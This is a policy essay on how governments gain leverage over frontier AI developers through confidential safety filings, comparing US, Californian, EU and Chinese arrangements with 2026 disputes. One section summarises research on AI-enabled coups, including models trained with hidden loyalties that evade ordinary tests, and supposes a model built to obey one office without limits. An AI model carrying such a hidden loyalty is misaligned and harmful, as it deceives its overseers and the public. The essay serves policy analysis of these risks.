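A published summary reduces leverage only to the extent that it includes the facts an official could use. The public reports required by California law summarize developers' risk assessments, but a company could comply while omitting a result that would embarrass it.

*Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, an online essay, suggests a stricter version. Each company would publish its redaction policy, hide only important intellectual property and very dangerous details, and say clearly when a redaction affected how readers should judge the risk. Outside experts with no conflict of interest would also review the report. Kolt and colleagues would also give independent experts much of the safety information that the government receives. If these experts could read the full text, the government would no longer be the only outsider that knew what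 it said. If an official exaggerated a test result in a private meeting, an expert with no stake in the dispute could contradict them. But the experts could also leak the report, so sharing it with them would make the company's secrets somewhat less safe.

Under delayed release, a filing would stay secret for a fixed period, such as six months, and then be published. During those months the government would still have most of its leverage. The threat of a leak would be weaker, because a leak would only cause the company's loss to happen sooner than it would from the scheduled publication.

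How much the leak threat shrinks depends on what the delay achieves. In the example, an immediate leak would cost the developer $0.5 billion. If scheduled publication would still cost it $0.4 billion, the leak adds only $0.1 billion, and a 40% risk of a leak is worth $40 million as a threat. If the company instead uses the six months to fix the problem, so that scheduled publication costs it just $0.1 billion, the leak adds $0.4 billion and the threat is worth $160 million, close to the original $200 million. The delays that help companies most therefore also preserve most of the leak threat.

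Lawmakers would also have to set the publication date in advance, because officials who could postpone it could offer a delay in exchange for a concession. Even delayed publication would discourage some abuses, because outsiders could later compare what an agency knew with what it demanded. The public waited about five years to learn how the FDIC had bargained with banks over tax refund loans.

### Publishing the government's requests and decisions

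Publishing companies' filings would not remove leverage that comes from control over a product's release. The James Madison Institute, a think tank, argues that if the White House vets models before release, it can extract concessions because it alone can hold up a developer's revenue. The government would have this power even if every test result were public. An alternative is to keep companies' secrets confidential and publish what officials ask for, what they decide and why.

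De Mooy (2026) gives a detailed version of this idea in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*. De Mooy accepts that the government should review powerful models and keep specific technical findings classified, but proposes that it publish the kinds of capability that trigger a review and set a maximum length for the review. If time ran out, the developer could release the model unless officials invoked a defined legal power to stop it. Each decision would come with written reasons and a way to appeal. The public would receive annual statistics on reviews and prompt notice of any restriction.

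Export controls are a precedent for publishing what rules cover while keeping officials' methods of assessment secret. For decades the government has published technical thresholds, such as the length of encryption keys, so that companies could tell whether the rules covered their products. Much of the AI industry, however, does not know which models the August framework covers, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that the framework is also supposed to set rules for confidentiality, intellectual property and the use of what developers hand over. If those rules were public, a developer's customers, investors and lawyers could tell when an official had broken them.

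Suppose that, in the earlier example, the filing stays confidential but the agency has to publish its demand and its reasons. If it asks the developer to fix the danger described in the filing, the chance of a sanction after refusal stays at 50% and leverage stays at $1 billion. If it asks for something unrelated, a court is more likely to block the sanction, so the chance falls to, say, 20%. The threat of the sanction is then worth $0.2 billion, and the possible leak adds another $0.2 billion, for total leverage of $0.4 billion. That is as low as in the best case for publishing the filing, but the developer's secrets stay confidential and the agency keeps its full leverage for legitimate demands.

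The government would object mainly on security grounds, since attackers could learn from news of a restriction that a model may have a serious weakness. The government could reduce this risk by giving its reasons in general terms and naming trusted partners only after the model's general release, when early access no longer matters. The Center for American Progress gives a reason to publish the names eventually. Without disclosure, an administration could give one party's national committee early access to a model before an election and refuse the other's, and voters might never find out.

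Existing law is also an obstacle to publication. According to Bot Mutiny, the government cites the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 as a ground for withholding both the August framework and its messages telling developers which partners it had cleared. The claim is plausible for the messages, because the partners' names came from companies' customer lists. It is harder to see why the framework's general rules, which the government wrote, would count as threat information shared by a company. Congress could settle this by stating that the Act does not cover the government's own rules and decisions.

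Releasing records only when someone requests them would be too slow to help a company during a dispute. *Declaration of Deana El-Mallawany* (2026), a court filing in Protect Democracy's lawsuit, states that by September 1 none of the four agencies had agreed to speed up the nonprofit's August 7 request, and two had not acknowledged it. OpenAI's limited preview of GPT-5.6 had lasted only 13 days. To help in time, agencies would have to publish their decisions automatically and within days.

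### Which 2026 cases this would reach

| 2026 case | Publishing companies' filings | Publishing requests and decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon designation | No effect | Little effect, because the threat was already public |
| Export controls | Little effect, because Amazon supplied the key report | Officials would have to give reasons and terms for relief |
| GPT-5.6 | Little effect, because OpenAI published its main results at launch | Would show the request, its legal basis and what OpenAI changed |
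| California's lawsuit against OpenAI | More evidence for other plaintiffs | Little effect, because the state announced its subpoena and lawsuit |
| European information requests | Would let developers compare themselves | Would show which companies the Commission spared, and why |

Publishing requests and decisions would have addressed the main source of pressure in the export control and GPT-5.6 cases, and would expose any favoritism in the European case. The European case is the only one in which publishing the companies' filings would clearly have helped. The first approach therefore fits the events of 2026 better, though five cases are too few to show that it always would.

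The export controls also provide a partial test, because the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic became public. Harvard Law Review noted that Bloomberg published it on June 16, four days after Anthropic received it. Lawyers could then see that Commerce had cited a rule about foreign military intelligence without explaining which military uses the models made possible. A customer sued a week later. But the controls stayed in place until June 30, so publishing the letter was not enough to end them quickly.

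The letter contained little about the models that anyone could dispute. It threatened criminal and civil penalties but gave no basis for the restrictions, according to the Bloomberg story carried by News Times. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) argued that Commerce could end speculation about its motives by explaining the threat, the steps that would resolve it and whether other models had similar weaknesses. Publishing a result from the pre-launch review would also have helped. CEPA, a think tank, noted that the US and UK governments had both reviewed Fable before its release. If the US government had been on record as raising no objection, it would have had to explain what changed in three days.

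Publicity is also dangerous because an agency that announces a harsh decision warns all other companies what might happen if they refuse. The head of the Commerce bureau behind the June order made that warning explicit to Congress. Hegseth threatened Anthropic publicly and still carried out the threat. Publication can restrain officials like these only if someone can overturn their decisions. The Center for American Progress proposes combining mandatory disclosure of any restriction on a model with court review and possibly a congressional override.

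Officials could also avoid a publication rule by making their demands orally, as they reportedly did on June 12, when they phoned Anthropic hours before the letter. Congress could require agencies to record any request to delay, limit or withdraw a model and to publish the record within a fixed time. It could also guarantee developers the right to publish such requests themselves, which banks often lack. Some companies would still keep quiet in the hope of better treatment.

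## Whether government leverage limits private power or concentrates power further

Rules that stop officials from making secret demands also weaken the government, which is the institution best able to make a large AI developer change course. Whether the rules are justified depends partly on whether government or private power is more dangerous. Some people want the government to have strong leverage over a few very powerful companies. Others fear an executive branch with secret leverage more than they fear the companies. The legal scholar Benton Heath argues that the government and its favored companies can also gain power together.

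### The case for an informed state with real leverage

Frontier developers know things about their models that outsiders cannot check, and they largely decide what to build, test and release. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes an industry with very little government oversight. Even the 2023 reporting order did not require companies to run particular tests.

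Until the summer of 2026, the companies also decided who could use their most powerful models first. Anthropic did this through Project Glasswing and OpenAI through Daybreak, according to the CNBC story *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). The chosen organizations often included major customers. Unelected executives decided whether a small hospital could search its own systems for flaws before attackers had similar tools, and the hospital had no say.

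Information alone would not give the government control over such decisions. If an agency learned that a developer had repeatedly lost control of its agents, as California learned about OpenAI, it could do little unless the developer had something to lose by ignoring the agency. Companies may also need the state's help to protect their models. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a finding by the research organization RAND that, without such help, it may be impossible to stop determined governments from stealing model weights.

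This argument assumes that officials will use their leverage to make AI safer. The Pentagon used its leverage over Anthropic to demand the removal of two safety limits.

### The danger of secret leverage in one office

Research on how AI could help a small group seize power supports the opposite view. In their 2025 report *AI-Enabled Coups*, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar start from the fact that anyone seizing power has needed many people's cooperation. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and civil servants can refuse an illegal order or tell the press about it. If AI systems could do these jobs, a leader would no longer need their cooperation.

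The report describes several ways this might happen. A leader could replace staff with AI systems that obey only the leader. Someone could train a model to have a hidden loyalty that ordinary tests would miss. A small group could also gain exclusive access to AI that was much better at hacking, weapons design or planning than anyone else's.

Confidential filings could help an official obtain an AI model that secretly obeys the president's office. Suppose a filing shows that a developer kept using an internal model after its safeguards failed. An official offers to overlook this if the developer supplies the government with a version that never refuses an order from the president's office. The public learns about neither the failure nor the special version, and a general who relies on the model assumes that it has the usual limits.

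There is no public evidence of such a bargain. The Center for American Progress, a critic, describes two other hypothetical abuses. In one, officials secretly dictate what a model may say as a condition of its release. In the other, they hold back one company's model while a competitor partly owned by the president's family launches its own.

Exclusive access is closer to current practice. Under the June order, the government can use a covered model before anyone else outside the developer. Heath warns in Just Security that a model might never reach the public, because the trusted partners' early access has no time limit. The White House could then have a much more capable model than Congress or the courts. That advantage would come from having the model, even if officials never used a filing to bargain.

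Leaving the companies alone also carries risks. Davidson and colleagues include company executives among the people who might seize power, since they have first access to new models and could build hidden loyalties into them. One remedy the paper proposes is sharing information about AI capabilities, and access to them, among several independent groups.

### The chokepoint state

Heath applies Farrell and Newman's "chokepoint effect" to domestic government. In what he calls the "Chokepoint State," the executive organizes much of its work around controlling access to things others need, and uses that control to reward allies, punish enemies and set rules.

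The June order invokes no statute that could compel developers to take part, so the government needs their cooperation. The leading developers have invested billions of dollars in AI and want protection from competitors. A joint process gives them some protection because they help write the rules and choose the trusted partners, and official approval makes them look responsible. The order says agencies will design the framework "with AI developers" and mentions no other group.

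Heath thinks companies confident of their influence may prefer this to a general law. As an example of how companies "borrow the legitimacy of the state," he cites an OpenAI executive who said the company would push for mandatory evaluations of advanced systems. That statement could also mean that OpenAI sincerely wants a public check on its decisions. A better test of the theory is whether the framework helps the leading developers while harming everyone else.

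### Do the leading developers benefit?

*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (Axios, 2026) reported that only companies taking part in the process would receive the framework's details. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported that the administration generally left smaller and open-source developers out of its discussions. The coalition, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, warned in its letter that this could "enable regulatory capture" and entrench the largest labs.

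*Declaration of Arthur E. Rothrock* (Rothrock, 2026) describes the harm to a company outside the process. Rothrock runs Legion LegalTech, the software company that sued over the June export controls. The company lost access to Fable in the middle of four large projects. It has considered moving some of its few engineers to backup systems, but it cannot judge whether this is worthwhile without knowing what might cause another shutdown. All its other developers work in Canada, so it also needs to know whether the framework restricts access by nationality.

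Rothrock made this statement in support of Protect Democracy's lawsuit, and Legion is a customer of the leading developers rather than a rival. His account therefore shows that secrecy hurts outsiders, but not that it helps the developers.

Keeping the review rules secret could help leading developers even if they dislike being reviewed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a leading developer loses $20 million for each day its launch is delayed and gains $2.5 million in extra sales for each day a smaller rival is delayed. A review takes 30 days, but a rival that cannot read the rules prepares badly and loses 90.

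| | Leader's delay | Rival's delay | Net cost to the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | None | None | $0 |
| Review under public rules | 30 days | 30 days | $525 million |
| Review under rules only the leader has read | 30 days | 90 days | $375 million |

The leader would prefer no review, but if there is one, it is $150 million better off with secret rules. A company in this position could sincerely complain about government reviews and still be glad the rules were unpublished. Anthropic, however, has asked for a transparent process set out in law.

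The treatment of open models fits the theory less well. The framework exempts them, according to three people cited in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) reported that the review is most likely to affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, while Meta and SpaceX might not have to take part. If the leading closed developers had designed the rules to protect themselves, they would be unlikely to have exempted their cheaper competitors.

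The theory could still hold if the favored company was Nvidia, which makes open models and sells the chips that many developers use. According to Axios, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, met President Trump and Commerce Secretary Lutnick the week before the August meetings, which Nvidia staff attended. The timing does not show that Huang obtained the exemption. Officials also had a policy reason to grant it, since they worried that heavy regulation would help China.

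The choice of trusted partners is better evidence for Heath's argument. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* suggested that membership might be "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America." The order does not specify what qualifies an organization, and Heath notes that the law firm A&O Shearman advised companies to approach the agencies early.

Companies that do so may have to give up secrets of their own. *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order on Advanced AI Innovation and Security*, a post on the law firm blog WSGR Data Advisor, warned that the government might ask partners to disclose sensitive information and agree to keep collaborating. That information could give officials leverage over many of the developers' customers as well as the developers.

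The developers also influence the list. In the records case that Bot Mutiny covered, the government said it drew the list from their confidential customer lists. If the process normally works this way, a company probably has to be a leading developer's customer before officials will consider it. Both the White House and the developers therefore help decide which businesses get the best tools first. It is unknown whether they have favored their friends, because outsiders cannot compare the companies they accepted with those they rejected.

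The developers have also lost power to the White House. They used to decide by themselves who got early access. OpenAI had to accept a limited launch that it did not want, even though it had signed a Pentagon contract and its chief executive had welcomed the June order. This counts against a reply Heath could make, that his theory predicts gains only for companies with good access to the president, which Anthropic lacked. The evidence fits an unequal partnership, in which the leading developers gain an advantage over outsiders but become more dependent on the government.

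### China's filing system

China's government has far more power over its AI developers. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in effect since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilize people, its provider must carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. In practice this covers ordinary chatbots. The measures exempt models that a company develops or uses but doesn't offer to the public, so these filings would miss the internal models covered by California's quarterly summaries.

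A technical standard published in 2024, TC260-003, explains what the assessment should show.

| Subject | What the 2024 standard asks for |
|---|---|
| Training data | Staff check at least 4,000 random items by hand and find at least 96% acceptable |
| Blocked keywords | A list of at least 10,000 |
| Test questions | A bank of at least 2,000 |
| Answers | At least 90% of a random sample are acceptable |
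| Refusals | The model refuses at least 95% of questions it should refuse, and at most 5% of those it should answer |

The standard lists 31 risks, beginning with content that violates "core socialist values," such as calls to overthrow the political system. It also covers discrimination, privacy and trade secrets. Unlike the US framework, it mainly addresses the content a model generates rather than whether the model could carry out a cyberattack.

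The CAC publishes the name, provider and filing number of each approved service, and had listed 302 by the end of 2024. It does not publish the companies' security assessments. The measures require officials to protect trade secrets, and Chinese law lets companies sue government agencies. But the CAC is also an office of the Communist Party, and the courts answer to the Party. A developer that thought officials had misused its filing could not count on an independent judge or a free press.

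The filing process changes how companies behave because the state can block the launch of a model that fails the tests. That pressure would be almost as strong if the CAC published every assessment. The Cairo Review lists other tools the state can use, including cybersecurity reviews, government purchasing, control over computing power and informal guidance through Party channels.

Chinese regulators could discipline technology companies before the generative AI filings existed. In 2020 they stopped the stock market listing of the payments company Ant Group soon after its founder, Jack Ma, criticized financial regulation. In 2022 the CAC fined the ride-hailing company Didi about 8 billion yuan. These cases suggest that the state's wider powers would make AI companies comply with much of what it wants even without the filings. They do not show how much the filings add, because neither company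 was primarily an AI developer. Researchers could learn more by comparing public chatbots with models sold only to businesses, whose developers do not need to file.

China is more open than the United States in one way, because anyone can read the scores a chatbot needs to pass there, while the White House withholds its framework. But published standards do little to protect a company if no independent court will enforce them. American developers are subject to secret rules but can sue in independent courts, one of which found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic.

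Military work also complicates the contrast. The Cairo Review reports that Anthropic has placed engineers inside the National Security Agency to help with cyber operations against China. It found no evidence that Chinese AI labs were as deeply involved with their country's military. A state can therefore have great power over private developers without sharing much of its own power with them.

### What decides which position fits

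Whether leverage checks the companies or adds to the concentration of power depends on who holds the information, whether courts can review its use, whether companies can refuse, and whether several independent bodies have access.

| | US federal framework | California | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the information? | White House offices, the NSA and the Commerce Department | Governor's emergency office; attorney general by subpoena | AI Office | CAC and its local branches |
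| Can courts review its use? | Formal orders, but informal requests are hard to challenge | Yes, once the state sues | Formal decisions | In law, but the courts are not independent |
| Can companies refuse? | In law, at some risk | Not the required filings, though they can contest a subpoena | No, though they can challenge a decision in court | Not if they want to offer a public chatbot |
| Do independent bodies share access? | No, the agencies answer to the president | Partly, because voters elect the attorney general separately | Little; the Office can appoint outside experts | No |

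The number of agencies matters less than who can give them orders. The Brennan Center notes that the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) are jointly responsible for setting up the classified tests. Sharing the work could improve the tests, but the president can direct all three agencies.

A right to refuse also gives companies little protection if officials can punish a refusal before a court acts. According to Ramkumar, industry executives said skipping the voluntary review would be risky, particularly if someone later raised concerns about the model's safety. Anthropic was able to refuse the Pentagon because it had many other customers and could go to court. But when the Commerce Department made Anthropic switch off its newest models, the dispute ended before any judge had ruled. Court review therefore has to be fast as well as independent.

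By these measures, California comes closest to checking private power, although its fines are small. The federal framework carries a greater risk of concentrating power, because one president controls both the information and the sanctions. If developers also help choose who benefits, Heath's concern applies too.

### Does dividing access weaken the state?

Dividing access among agencies could weaken the government's ability to restrain AI companies. A developer's legal team can prepare a single account of what happened, but if five agencies each hold part of the evidence, none may notice that a failed safeguard and a missing test concern the same model. The company can cooperate with the friendliest agency and spend months disputing the authority of the others. Extra copies of a filing also create more opportunities for someone to steal or leak it.

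Skilled staff are also scarce. The Brennan Center reports that the administration has cut CISA's staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials. Giving such an agency part of the work could leave that part poorly done.

If an agency has a 50% chance of imposing a $2 billion sanction on a developer that refuses its demand, and no chance if the developer agrees, its leverage is $1 billion. A second body might have to approve the sanction. If that body approves 90% of sanctions that enforce safety demands but only 20% of those that enforce unrelated demands, the agency has $900 million of leverage for safety demands and $200 million for unrelated ones. But if the second body lacks the staff to tell them apart and approves half of each, leverage falls to $500 million for both. The agency would then lose much of its power to fix real dangers, and it would have more power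 to make improper demands than under competent review.

However, sharing information does not have to slow the government down. In 1959 the United States set up a system called CRITIC to carry urgent intelligence warnings. Hastings-Woodhouse reports that in its first year, the system cut the time a warning took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. According to a 1979 account, the system sent each warning to all its recipients at once.

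Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a similar channel for a government-run AI project. Reports of dangerous capabilities would go to the project's leaders, an internal audit team and a separate group that monitors risk. Congress would give a board of technical experts the legal authority to block decisions such as training a new model.

Something similar could work for private models. The executive could restrict a dangerous model immediately, but the restriction would end after a week unless a board that had seen the same evidence approved it. Under that rule, the government would have needed the board's approval to keep its June export controls past seven days, whereas it kept them in force for 18 on its own authority. A president who could dismiss the board's members at will might still control its decisions. A court would be harder to control, because the president cannot dismiss federal judges.
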